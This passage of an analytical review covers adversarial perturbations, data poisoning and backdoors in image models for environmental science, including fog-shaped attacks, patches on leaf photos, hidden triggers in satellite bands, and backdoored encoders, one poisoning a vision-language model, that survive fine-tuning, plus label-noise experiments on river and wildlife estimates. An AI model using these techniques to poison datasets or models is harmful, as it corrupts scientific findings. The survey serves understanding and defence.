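Their survey also describes an attack on cloud detection by Du and colleagues, in which a pattern laid over a cloudless scene made a model detect clouds. Researchers usually discard cloudy pixels, so a pattern like this could remove a place from a study without changing its land-cover label.

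### Perturbations that look like fog

The closest thing to an equal-size comparison comes from FogFool, an attack that hides the perturbation in artificial fog (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*). Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) had earlier used cloud shapes in a similar way in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*.

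FogFool builds fog in six layers, from coarse to fine, using Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique for producing natural-looking textures. It then blends 60% fog with 40% original scene. Over 20 rounds, it uses the gradient to adjust the fog instead of the scene's individual pixels, and smooths the fog after each round.

Zhuang and colleagues first tested fog of the same density without these adjustments, and most of their eight networks kept more than 90% of their normal accuracy. With the adjustments, and with access to the weights, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of the UC Merced images that the networks had classified correctly. On a larger set, NWPU-RESISC45, it succeeded on 99.96%.

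Under the published settings, each round of adjustment changes the fog by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, and fog values have a weight of 0.48 in the final pixel value. Over 20 rounds, the adjustments can therefore change a pixel by up to about 10 brightness levels out of 255, compared with plain fog smoothed in the same way. Most of the damage came from these small, coordinated adjustments, even though the plain fog changed the image far more.

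FogFool makes the whole image visibly hazy, so a user might reject it or a cloud filter might remove it. The haze is harder to recognise as tampering than a faint pixel pattern, but easier to notice.

FogFool's advantage in transferring to other networks also varies between datasets. Zhuang and colleagues computed the fog on three networks together and tested it on five others. It succeeded on 83.7% of the NWPU-RESISC45 images, against 76.3% for the best rival attack, but on UC Merced the rates were 51.6% and 50.6%. FogFool also has no fixed limit on how much it may change a pixel. The team attributes the transfer to broad fog shifting the internal features of different networks in similar ways. By their measure, this similarity was clearly higher for fog on NWPU-RESISC45 (0.45 against 0.38), but on UC Merced the best two methods tied at 0.39.

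All the attacked networks mostly classified fogged images of chaparral, a dry shrubland, as forest, an error with an obvious ecological meaning. Other errors depended on the network. ResNet50 tended to misclassify images as golf courses, and DenseNet201 as rivers.

### Small patches on diseased leaves

An attacker can also leave most of the image untouched. *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 21,397 photographs of cassava leaves from Uganda, most of them taken by farmers. Experts had labelled each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases or types of pest damage.

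Wu and colleagues changed up to four squares in each image, which together covered about 2% of it. Their method chooses the positions by colour, texture and how much weight the model gives to each part of the image, then uses the gradient to compute a pattern for each square. With four squares changed, three transformer models kept 7% or less of their previously correct answers, while two others kept 25% and 39%.

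Placing the patches carefully did little more harm than placing them at random. With four randomly placed patches, the most robust model kept 41% of its correct answers, and another model did slightly worse than it had with the chosen positions. This control varied only the patches' positions, so it doesn't measure how much harm a plain sticker of the same size would do.

The attack reduced accuracy much more for some diseases than for others. Mosaic disease made up 61% of the photographs, and 86% of the correct answers for it remained correct after the attack. Only 41% remained correct for bacterial blight and 39% for green mite damage, which were both much rarer. A disease survey using the altered photographs would therefore miss a larger share of the rarer problems, while the results for mosaic disease would keep the overall score up.

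Wu and colleagues added the patches on a computer and had access to the models' internals. They note that they did not test printed patches, which would have to work despite leaf movement and changes in camera distance and light.

### Whether an attacker can reach the pixels

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many of these attacks are practical. They think an adversary probably could not inject noise directly into a remote sensor. Changing the pixels later would mean breaking into the analyst's network, and an intruder who had done that could do more destructive things. They therefore assume that the attacker must alter the object itself, with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces. On that basis, they conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

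This reasoning fits a military force that controls both its sensors and its network. An ecologist's images may pass through a provider, a repackager and a host, any of whom could change a file without touching the satellite or the ecologist's computer. Mei and colleagues define digital attacks as changes to pixel values after a device has captured the image. The sensor objection therefore fails for a dataset that a stranger has republished. It is stronger for files that come straight from an official archive, because the attacker would have to get into the provider's systems.

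Zhang and colleagues also point out that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective, and this applies to shared files too. Someone who can replace a satellite tile could substitute an older picture of the same forest without computing a gradient. A small perturbation has the advantage of leaving the clearing visible, so a person who compares the picture with another image from the same date will find nothing missing.

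Physical attacks are harder to carry out on satellite images. If each pixel covers ten metres of ground, a patch 16 pixels wide, like those on the cassava photographs, would be 160 metres across.

### Compression, resizing and reprojection

A perturbation in a shared file also has to survive whatever happens to the file before analysis. Zhuang and colleagues compressed their altered UC Merced images as JPEGs at a quality setting of 50. In a separate test, they discarded half the pixels at random and rebuilt a smoother image from the rest. They compared FogFool with two standard white-box attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. These are the success rates for two of the networks:

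| Attack | ResNet50, no processing | ResNet50, JPEG | DenseNet121, no processing | DenseNet121, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 21.6% | 100% | 23.8% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 22.8% |
| FogFool | 96.6% | 30.1% | 96.5% | 68.3% |

JPEG compression removed most of the effect of all three attacks on ResNet50, including FogFool. The attacks differed more after smoothing, because it erases fine pixel patterns but leaves broad ones. The lowest success rate in the table is still more than one image in five, which could matter in a study of a rare class.

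*GeoShield* (2025) reports more durable perturbations with a benign purpose, which is to stop AI models from working out where personal photographs were taken. Even after heavy compression or blurring, the models' location errors stayed well above those for unaltered photographs.

Resizing has had less thorough testing. Wu and colleagues enlarged or shrank their patches by 20% and pasted them back into otherwise unchanged photographs. The share of correct answers that survived rose from 68% to 72%, so the attack became slightly weaker. Rotating the patches by 15 degrees had a similar effect, raising it to 73%. These figures do not show what happens when a user resizes a whole image. Most of the classification tests fed altered images to the network at the size it expected, whereas a user may resize a downloaded file first. (Image-scaling attacks exploit that step deliberately.)

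The tests above do not cover reprojection, which moves an image onto a different map grid and usually calculates each new pixel from several old ones. Judging from the other results, it should smooth the image slightly and so weaken fine patterns more than it weakens fog.

### Wrong labels and wrong findings

These studies count wrong labels but don't calculate how they change a forest area, a disease rate or a trend. The same count can correspond to very different findings. For example, in a set of 100 forest tiles and 100 shrubland tiles, an attack that causes 40 wrong labels has a success rate of 20%. The forest total doesn't change if 20 forest tiles are labelled as shrubland and 20 shrubland tiles as forest, but it rises by 40% if all 40 are shrubland tiles labelled as forest.

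The test collections also differ from the data used to make most environmental maps. UC Merced has 100 pictures of each class, so no class is rare. The pictures are in ordinary colour and show details about 30 centimetres across, whereas Sentinel-2 records 13 bands with pixels at least ten metres wide. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger images are easier to attack. Extra bands might have the same effect, but experiments on aerial photographs can't show whether they do.

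The experimenters also try to alter as many test images as possible to measure how vulnerable a model is. Someone who wanted to create a false trend could alter only the images from certain years or places and leave the test images alone. The model's measured accuracy would then stay the same.

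## Experiments that alter the images a model learns from

Poisoning alters images before a model is trained on them, and one altered training set can affect everyone who uses it. Evasion, by contrast, requires an attacker to alter every image the model is meant to misread. In the experiments below, researchers planted backdoors in their own copies of image collections or in models they had trained themselves.

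### How a model learns the shortcut

*BadPatches* (2025), a paper on backdoors in vision models, explains that a model trained on a poisoned set learns the real task from the untouched images and a shortcut from the altered ones. The shortcut links the trigger to the target class, which is the answer the attacker wants.

A linear classifier shows why ordinary tests miss the shortcut. As in the earlier example, a positive score means "cleared" and a negative one "forest". Let t be 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't:

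score = evidence from the scene − w × t

Here w is the weight the model has learned for the trigger. The attacker's training images show clearings with the trigger, labeled "forest". To fit those labels, the model has to make w larger than the evidence that the land is cleared. Once w exceeds 0.4, the model classifies a clearing with a score of 0.4 as "forest" if the trigger is present. In an image without the trigger, t is 0 and the last term disappears however large w is, so testing on such images gives no information about w. A deep network has no single weight for the trigger, but it can learn a similar link between the trigger and the label.

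Poisoning may still reduce clean accuracy a little, because the model also learns wrong labels for the scenes themselves. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is usually the share of triggered test images that the model puts in the target class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a typical design, with poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20% and one test set, used both untouched and with the trigger stamped on the images.

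*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks, which change the labels as well as the images, from "clean-label" attacks, which leave the labels correct. Wrong labels push the model towards relying on the trigger because nothing else in the picture explains them, but anyone who compares the picture with its label can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the altered pictures labelled "forest" do show forest, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. However, the model could also learn to recognise forest from the rest of the picture, which makes it less likely to rely on the trigger.

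### One altered pixel per image

In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) altered one pixel in every training image of a chosen class. They used two sets of 32×32-pixel images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). In each image of the chosen class, such as aeroplanes, they set the blue value of the same pixel to zero, changing one of the image's 3,072 colour values. They did not change the labels, and they didn't need to know anything about the networks that would learn from the images.

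They trained six networks on the altered collections, then made the same change to test images of a second class. The table shows the percentage of those images that each network got wrong, compared with the same design trained and tested on the original data.

| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, tampered | SVHN, original | SVHN, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
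| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18 adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

The adapted ResNet-18's accuracy during training on CIFAR-10 did not reveal the tampering, because the curves for the original and tampered data looked alike. However, the validation images (those held back to monitor training) also had the altered pixel. The experiment was designed so that networks would also fail on aeroplanes without the pixel, which would confirm that they relied on it. Alberti and colleagues note that a real attacker would not want this failure. A test on held-out images from the same tampered release could therefore miss their attack, but a test on unaltered images of aeroplanes from another source should reveal it.

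Alberti and colleagues expect JPEG compression or a simple smoothing filter to remove a single-pixel mark. Preliminary trials suggested that larger photographs would need more altered pixels.

### Backdoors in aerial and satellite images

*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) credits Brewer and colleagues with the first backdoor tests on satellite images. Brewer's group ran the *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, which began in 2019 at William & Mary's geoLab. They put a white square, 25 pixels wide, in the corner of some UC Merced images, gave those images false labels, and trained a VGG-16 network on the altered and unaltered images together. The network classified normal images as usual but misclassified those with the square. The attack also worked on a collection of road-quality images. The square covers about 1% of a UC Merced image, but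 anyone who opens the file can see it.

In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) made the trigger much harder to see. They used a wavelet transform, which separates an image's broad variations in brightness and colour from its fine detail. They mixed the broad variations of a composite picture into each poisoned image but kept the image's own detail, so buildings and trees stayed sharp and the overall look changed only slightly. One version of the composite blended pictures from ten classes, and the other joined strips of those pictures side by side.

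They poisoned 30% of the training images and moved each one's label to the next class in the list. They also ran the white-square attack under the same conditions. These are the results for the ResNet18 network:

| Trigger | UC Merced, clean accuracy | UC Merced, attack success | AID, clean accuracy | AID, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
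| Wavelet, blended composite | 92.2% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Wavelet, strips | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

The strips did more damage than the blend but left faint horizontal bands in the pictures. With every trigger, the attacks succeeded more often on AID, perhaps because the networks were trained on more examples of the trigger. Thirty percent of the training set is 1,500 images for AID and 315 for UC Merced.

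An accuracy of 92% on clean images would not worry someone who had never trained the same network on unpoisoned data. However, Dräger and colleagues count any wrong class as a successful attack, so their success rates include some ordinary mistakes. Their tables also omit how a cleanly trained network performs on the same triggered images, which would show how much of the damage came from the images' altered appearance alone.

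The false labels would be easy to find. If the classes were in alphabetical order, the label shift would turn forest into freeway and river into runway. With 30% of labels wrong, a person checking 20 random images would have less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing no mistakes. The hidden trigger therefore keeps the attack hidden only if nobody looks at the labels. Poisoning fewer images would make the wrong labels rarer, but Dräger and colleagues found that lower poisoning rates generally made the attack less successful.

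The same team also attacked segmentation, which is closer to how researchers calculate areas. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that segmentation is a harder target because the model classifies every pixel and uses the surrounding context. The white square had little effect on some networks. With the square present, PSPNet mislabelled 15.5% of pixels in Vaihingen and 8.6% in Zurich, which may be mostly ordinary error. The blended wavelet trigger, which covers the whole image, raised these figures to 85% and 90%. PSPNet's F1 score on clean images fell by only about one point, from 83.1% to 82.3% in Vaihingen and from 77.9% to 76.8% in Zurich.

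The published Zurich maps, which were made with another network, show water as railway whenever the trigger was present. Railway follows water in the list of classes, so this error comes from the label shift. An attacker could have chosen a more believable replacement, such as grass, and a survey of the triggered images would then have found almost no water.

These experiments used three-band images. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* that satellite files have more bands in which to hide a trigger. They used the full 13-band version of EuroSAT, poisoned 10% of the training images in each class, and chose "River" as the target. They ranked the bands by how important each was for the model to recognise rivers, then compared triggers in all the bands, in the six most important, and in the other seven. Because the six included red,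 green and blue, a trigger in the other seven would not appear in a natural-colour preview, and a person checking the pictures by eye would miss it.

Islam and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than someone who uploads a dataset. This attacker controls the training and delivers a finished model to a client, such as a small company or local agency without the computing power to train its own.

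### Poisoned pretrained models

Users of pretrained models are in a similar position to that client, and one poisoned model could affect many studies. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) notes that providers in many fields publish a model's weights but not its training data, which makes a poisoned release hard to audit. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs of undetectable backdoors also concern an attacker who trains the model.

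Users normally fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on their own labelled images, which can overwrite a backdoor. One earlier attack had a success rate of 99% when users left part of the model unchanged and 0% when they retrained all of it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until users fine-tune the model and survives full fine-tuning. The researchers planted it in encoders, the parts of models that turn images into lists of numbers for later steps to use.

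In the remote-sensing test, the attacker prepared each encoder with images from NWPU-RESISC45. The victim then fine-tuned it on UC Merced images that the attacker had not altered. The target class was "parking lot".

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labelled "parking lot" | Images that the trigger changed to "parking lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% |
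| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

The last column is the fairest measure because it leaves out real parking lots and images the model already classified as parking lots. On that measure, the best earlier targeted attack reached only 18% with ResNet-50. The CLIP results varied widely between runs.

Testing the encoder before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, the attacker and the victim used different images from NWPU-RESISC45. The poisoned ResNet-50 gave the target label to 0.01% of triggered images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards.

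The attacker must guess what the victim will use the model for. When Jin and colleagues prepared a network for photographs of house numbers but the victim fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of answers. Land cover may be easy to anticipate, since so many users want the same few classes, such as forest, water and cropland. Fine-tuning can erase the backdoor if it includes most of the poisoned images with their correct labels. A specialised defence found and repaired the poisoned CLIP models, but it works only on CLIP.

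All three encoders were general-purpose models. There seems to be no published backdoor attack on a dedicated geospatial model such as Tessera or AlphaEarth, so the risk to these models is inferred from similar ones. If a provider distributes ready-made embeddings instead of weights, the trigger would have to be in the satellite images before the provider processes them.

Research on vision-language models has also relied mainly on ordinary photographs. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), a poisoned encoder made the model LLaVA-1.5 misdescribe pictures containing the trigger and answer questions about them incorrectly, but the model handled other pictures normally. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an attack called VLOOD that does not need the model's original training data, so an attacker could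 start from a model that someone else has published.

### Backdoor-like features in untampered data

Models can learn similar shortcuts from datasets that nobody has tampered with. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of the "tennis ball" class in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The class is so distinctive that a small change to another picture can make a model classify it as a tennis ball. The paper argues that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without strong assumptions about what the data should look like.

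*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for the source of these natural backdoors. Patterns built using 100 images and three normally trained networks also worked on other networks trained on ImageNet. This suggests that the networks had learned the same weaknesses from their shared training data.

In *Statistical Adversaries* (July 2026), Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski searched ImageNet, rather than a model, for patterns with strong statistical links to particular labels, and used controls to remove chance correlations. When they tested the remaining patterns on models, the outputs shifted in predictable directions, and the effect carried over to models of different designs. The patterns had more targeted effects than generic image corruption but were weaker than a typical planted trigger. They tended to move a class up the model's ranking of possible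 answers without consistently putting it first.

The study covers everyday photographs, and environmental collections may have different shortcuts. For example, if most of the lynx pictures in a camera-trap archive come from one camera, a model could learn to associate that camera's background with lynx and then overcount lynx in new pictures from the same spot. The background would act as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

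### Whether haze, a sensor fault or a season could be a trigger

A planted backdoor can change a finding only if its trigger appears in the images being analysed. Suppose that a backdoor makes a model report "forest" regardless of what the land looks like. If the trigger covers a representative share q of a region and works on a share s of the images that contain it, then:

mapped loss with the backdoor = normal mapped loss × (1 − q × s)

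In the hypothetical region from earlier, a sound model mapped 199.6 km² of forest loss. With q at 30% and s at 90%, the mapped loss falls by 27% to 145.7 km². If the trigger were absent one year and present the next, the map would falsely show a decline in deforestation.

With a natural trigger, such as haze, the attacker would not need to alter those images. The attacker might not need to alter the training images either, only to relabel those that already contained haze. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* demonstrates this approach with everyday objects that already appear in collections such as ImageNet. Relabelling the pictures that contain a particular object makes them usable for training a backdoor into a model.

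A common trigger has the drawback of also appearing in test images, although it may have little effect on the overall score. If haze covered 5% of the test images for the hypothetical region and the backdoor worked on 90% of them, recall would fall from 90% to about 86% and overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested the hazy images separately would easily see the problem if the images were labelled correctly.

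Haze is a plausible trigger because smoke from fires set to clear land hangs over the places that a deforestation study needs to measure. However, researchers often mask out haze and cloud, which would remove the trigger. A seasonal trigger would be harder to filter out. A backdoor tied to the brown, leafless look of a dry-season forest could affect a large share of a year's images, but a test set covering the whole year would also contain many such images and could reveal the backdoor.

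Some sensor and processing artefacts meet the requirements for a backdoor trigger better. The offset that ESA added to Sentinel-2 files in January 2022 is present in every later file unless a host or user removes it. A backdoor triggered by the offset would do nothing on test images from before that date but would affect every uncorrected image afterwards. The attacker would need to include the offset in the poisoned training images, and a user who rescaled each image before analysis might remove it by accident.

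Nobody appears to have demonstrated a backdoor in environmental images with haze, a sensor artefact or a season as its trigger. In 2022, Xu and colleagues described physical triggers in Earth observation as an open question. They cite a successful case from driving research where a sticker made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit. FogFool shapes artificial fog to fool models already trained on clean data, so it doesn't demonstrate such a backdoor.

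The closest demonstration comes from wireless communication. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a backdoor in a system that sends images by radio. Natural fading of the signal can trigger it, so the attacker does not have to act once the system is in use. Ambient conditions can therefore serve as a trigger, but the attack depended on training the sender and receiver together with a simulated radio channel, which gives an attacker much more control than relabeling pictures in a public archive.

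A backdoor with a natural trigger differs from an honest labeling mistake mainly in intent. If analysts often mistook clearings for forest in hazy images, a model trained on their labels could learn to make the same error, as it could from a deliberate backdoor.

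## Experiments that corrupt labels and follow the effect to the result

Most attack experiments end with a count of wrong labels. Two experiments that deliberately corrupted training labels measured results closer to the quantities that scientists publish. In one, a team redrew the outlines of Amazonian rivers and retrained a model that maps water. In the other, ecologists mislabelled camera-trap photographs and recalculated three common measures of wildlife.

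### Shrunken and swollen rivers

Kothari, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Inland Water Body Segmentation*, studied what happens when annotators draw the edges of water badly. They used 1,263 Sentinel-1 radar images of the Amazon basin, each with a mask that marks every pixel as water or land. They made the masks from Sentinel-2 images by applying a cut-off to a water index.

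The team eroded the water in a third of the training and validation masks, removing pixels from the edge of each water body. They dilated the water in another third, adding pixels to the edges, and left the remaining third unchanged. They repeated each operation until the share of changed pixels reached a set limit. They then trained a U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on each version of the data and tested each one on 253 images with unaltered masks.

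Erosion affects narrow rivers far more than lakes. If each pass strips a border one pixel wide, a river three pixels wide loses two-thirds of its area in the first pass and disappears in the second. A square lake 100 pixels across loses only about 4% in the first pass.

The first results, from 2025, were for the U-Net:

| Limit on changed pixels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision |
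|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.955 | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.955 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.97 |
| 12% | 0.955 | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.96 |
| 15% | 0.954 | 0.890 | 0.866 | 0.97 |
| 17% | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.854 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.902 | 0.830 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.759 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.828 | 0.818 | 0.588 | 0.72 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the mapped water area as a share of the true area, not a published score. It is recall divided by precision. Recall is the correctly mapped water area divided by the true water area, and precision is the correctly mapped area divided by the total mapped area, so their ratio is the mapped area divided by the true area.

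Up to the 15% limit, the scores barely changed. The model trained with a 2% limit did slightly better than the one trained on clean masks, so differences this small are probably due to chance. At 20%, accuracy was less than one percentage point below its starting value, but the estimated water area had fallen from 97% to 92% of the true area. A researcher who saw only the accuracy of 94.6% would have little reason to worry, since four different models trained on the clean masks all scored between 95.3% and 95.7%. At 30%, the estimated area was 72% of the true area, but accuracy had also dropped to 83%, which would be hard to miss.

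These area estimates may be too optimistic. The ratio is exact only if precision and recall refer to water alone and are calculated over all the test pixels together. For a single class, F1 equals the Dice score, but at the 30% limit the published F1 is 0.567 and the published Dice is 0.253. The two may differ because precision, recall and F1 are averages over water and land. Recall for water alone would then be twice the published recall minus the recall for land. That gives 0.77 for clean masks, 0.68 at the 20% limit and 0.18 at the 30% limit, so the model trained on the worst masks would have missed most of the water.

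Although the team had shrunk as many masks as it had enlarged, the model missed more water and labelled less land as water as the limit rose. A U-Net gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the team counted scores above 0.5 as water. More corruption made these scores blurrier, which may have pushed many river pixels below the cut-off. Even models trained on clean masks failed to trace the narrowest tributaries completely, so a study of small streams would probably be affected more than a study of total water area.

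The limits also overstate how many labels were wrong. A third of the masks did not change, and by the 25% limit some masks had no water left for erosion to remove.

In later tests, Kothari and colleagues found that the performance of most other networks declined gradually, without the U-Net's sudden drop. A gradual decline could be harder for a user to notice. The team attributes the odd behaviour of one exception, Mask2Former, to its design and the small dataset.

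The team also found accidental errors in its own "clean" masks. Some marked land as water because the cut-off was wrong for that image. Others were incomplete because part of the Sentinel-2 image was missing, and most of these came from a few regions. In the examples shown, the U-Net traced the water well anyway, but the scoring counted its correct pixels as mistakes.

### Three measures of wildlife

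Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, traced the effect of wrong labels on ecological estimates. They had 82,300 labelled images from 176 cameras in the Maasai Mara, a savannah in Kenya, and 40,308 from 148 cameras in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. Experts had labelled the images and then rechecked a tenth of each species' images. If more than 3% of that sample was wrong, they relabelled all the images of that species.

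The team made six versions of each training set, with between 1% and 50% of the labels wrong. To choose believable mistakes, they looked up which species iNaturalist users most often confuse with each animal. They trained a ResNet50 network on each version and used it to label images outside its training set. They discarded labels with a confidence below 70%, calculated each ecological measure from the rest, and compared it with the same measure from the expert labels.

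Species richness is the number of wild species a camera records during the survey. One correctly labelled photograph is enough to add a species to the count.

Occupancy is the probability that a species is present at a site. Ecologists can't simply count the cameras that photographed the species, because an animal can live nearby without passing the lens. They divide the survey into several occasions and record whether the camera detected the species on each one. If the species occupies a share ψ of the sites, and a camera at an occupied site detects it with probability p on each of K occasions, then:

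share of cameras with at least one record = ψ × [1 − (1 − p)^K]

If a species occupies 60% of camera sites (ψ) and a camera at an occupied site has a 30% chance of recording it on each occasion (p), only 50% of the cameras record it over five occasions. An occupancy model estimates p from the pattern of repeated detections and non-detections, then uses p to estimate ψ. The basic model allows for missed animals but assumes that every record is correct.

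Bevan and colleagues were mainly interested in what influences occupancy. In Kenya, they estimated how it changed with distance from human infrastructure, such as settlements, farms and dams. In Nepal, they compared the national park with unprotected land.

The third measure, the daily activity pattern, is a curve showing when a species is active over 24 hours. The team compared the curves from expert and model labels by the area they share, which is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they never overlap. For example, suppose the expert labels put 60% of a species' activity at night, the model's labels put 40% there, and the curves otherwise have the same shape. The curves then share an area of 0.4 at night and 0.4 during the day, so the overlap is 0.8.

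### What the mislabelled photographs changed

Species richness stayed close to the expert figures with up to 10% of the training labels wrong. Beyond that, the models recorded too few species, especially in Nepal, where the training set was smaller. Activity patterns also stayed accurate until about 10%. After that, they overlapped less with the expert curves, and fewer species had the 20 detections that the team required to draw a curve. The inaccurate curves mostly showed too much daytime activity.

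The 70% confidence threshold accounts for much of the lost richness. If 40% of the training photographs of a species have the wrong label, a network that has learned those proportions will give even a clear photograph of the animal a confidence of about 60%, and the threshold will remove the label even if it is correct. Bevan and colleagues found that rarer species disappeared in this way. The threshold was meant to remove doubtful labels, but combined with noise in the training set, it made species seem absent when they were not. It also made the remaining results look better than they were, because the comparisons with the expert estimates left out species that had vanished.

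How well the models recovered occupancy patterns depended heavily on the species. In Kenya, the expert labels showed that four species were more likely to occur farther from infrastructure and three closer to it, with little evidence of an effect for the other 13. The models consistently recovered the responses of elephants and zebras with up to 10% label noise. They missed the response of eland and were inconsistent for topi, both antelopes. They also produced responses that the expert labels did not support, including for hippopotamuses and vervet monkeys.

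One of these false responses was that of Grant's gazelle. The expert labels gave no clear evidence that infrastructure affected it, but in many of the models' labels it appeared more common close to infrastructure. Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar, did show that pattern across many of the models. Bevan and colleagues concluded that the models had mixed up the two species, so Grant's gazelle appeared to respond to people in the same way as Thomson's.

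Confusing the two species distorts the results more for Grant's gazelle because it is rarer. The training set had 5,580 images of Thomson's gazelle and 543 of Grant's. If a model labels 5% of the Thomson's images as Grant's and correctly identifies 90% of the Grant's images, more than a third of its "Grant's gazelle" labels are wrong. Occupancy estimates are even more sensitive, because one false record can make an empty site look occupied. At a 1% error rate, a camera with 200 photographs of Thomson's gazelle has an 87% chance of producing at least one false Grant's record, if the errors are independent and pass the confidence threshold.

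Expert labels from Nepal showed that sambar, a large deer, were more likely to occur inside the national park than outside it. This pattern was missing from the results of the ResNet50 trained on unaltered labels, but it appeared in the results of some models trained on heavily altered data. The match was accidental, because models trained on worse data labelled a wider range of other species as sambar, and these false records produced the pattern. Chital (another deer) and grey langurs were also more common in the park, so mistaking either for sambar would have this effect.

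In the expert labels, the nilgai, an antelope with only 185 training images, was the only one of the eight Nepalese species more likely to occur outside the park than inside it. The models never recovered this response to protection, so a study that relied on them would have missed it.

### Classifier scores and ecological accuracy

Bevan and colleagues also tested whether an ecologist could have detected these errors from the usual classifier scores. For each species, they compared the model's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 with the error in the ecological estimate. As expected, classification got worse as they added wrong labels, but classifier performance did not correlate with the accuracy of the occupancy results. When they changed the network design or reduced the training data, they found a weak correlation. Activity patterns followed classifier performance more closely.

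In an earlier version of the paper, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) suggest that this difference comes from how many detections each measure needs. A model can mislabel most of the zebra photographs from a camera without changing the record that zebras were there. An activity curve needs correct detections throughout the day and night, so losing the night-time ones changes its shape. Confusing two species also distorts an occupancy result less if both respond to people in the same way. Many of the Kenyan grazers look alike and have similar habits, while the Nepalese species responded to protection in more varied ways.

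The sambar result also weakens the correlation between classification error and ecological error, because a worse classifier gave an answer that seemed more accurate when compared with the expert one. Species that disappear from the results weaken it too, since they no longer count as errors. The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence that label noise is harmless to occupancy estimates, but it does mean that a high F1 score is a poor guide to whether a particular species' response is right.

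### A poor classifier and a similar answer

A French study of lynx and their prey is a counterexample, because its ecological results changed little despite poor classification. Gimenez, Kervellec and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference...*, trained a network on photographs from the Jura county and used it to label photographs from neighbouring Ain. Its recall for chamois, a goat-like mountain animal, was 81% in the Jura photographs but 8% in those from Ain, where it often labelled chamois as roe deer. The errors arose because the network worked poorly in a new place, a common problem with camera-trap models, and not because anyone had tampered with the labels.

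The team then estimated where lynx, chamois and roe deer occurred and how often lynx shared sites with their prey, once with hand labels for both areas and once with the network's labels for Ain. The occupancy estimates were similar, and the confidence intervals for chamois overlapped. The estimated detection probabilities agreed to three decimal places, which is surprisingly close given a recall of 8%.

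Two features of the design favoured this result. First, the team pooled detections by month, so one correctly labelled photograph was enough to record a species at a site for that month. Ain had 780 chamois photographs, and a recall of 8% leaves about 62 with the right label. If those were spread across the 11 Ain sites, they could still show chamois at most of them. Second, the second dataset kept the hand labels for Jura, which had 18 of the 29 sites, so the network's errors could affect only the other 11.

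The one shift in the predator-prey results was that, with the network's labels, the estimated probability of finding lynx was higher at sites with only roe deer and lower at sites with only chamois. Gimenez and colleagues think this may have happened because the network labelled many chamois as roe deer. They also warn that the overall agreement might not hold with weekly or daily pooling, or with a more complex model in which occupancy depends on habitat.

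The French and Kenyan results are compatible. The French team mostly asked whether a species was present, which a few correct photographs can establish. The spurious responses in Kenya arose in estimates of how presence changed with distance from people, where false records in the wrong places can create a pattern.

### Evenly spread mistakes and real ones

Both corruption experiments used simulated mistakes. Kothari and colleagues call their altered masks adversarial attacks, but they changed the masks by a fixed rule that did not depend on what the model had learned, and did not calculate which changes would do the most damage. Bevan and colleagues spread wrong labels evenly across species and acknowledge that real mistakes would probably cluster, for example in night-time photographs. They cite earlier work showing that evenly spread noise harms neural networks less than concentrated noise,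 so their 10% figure is not a general safety limit.

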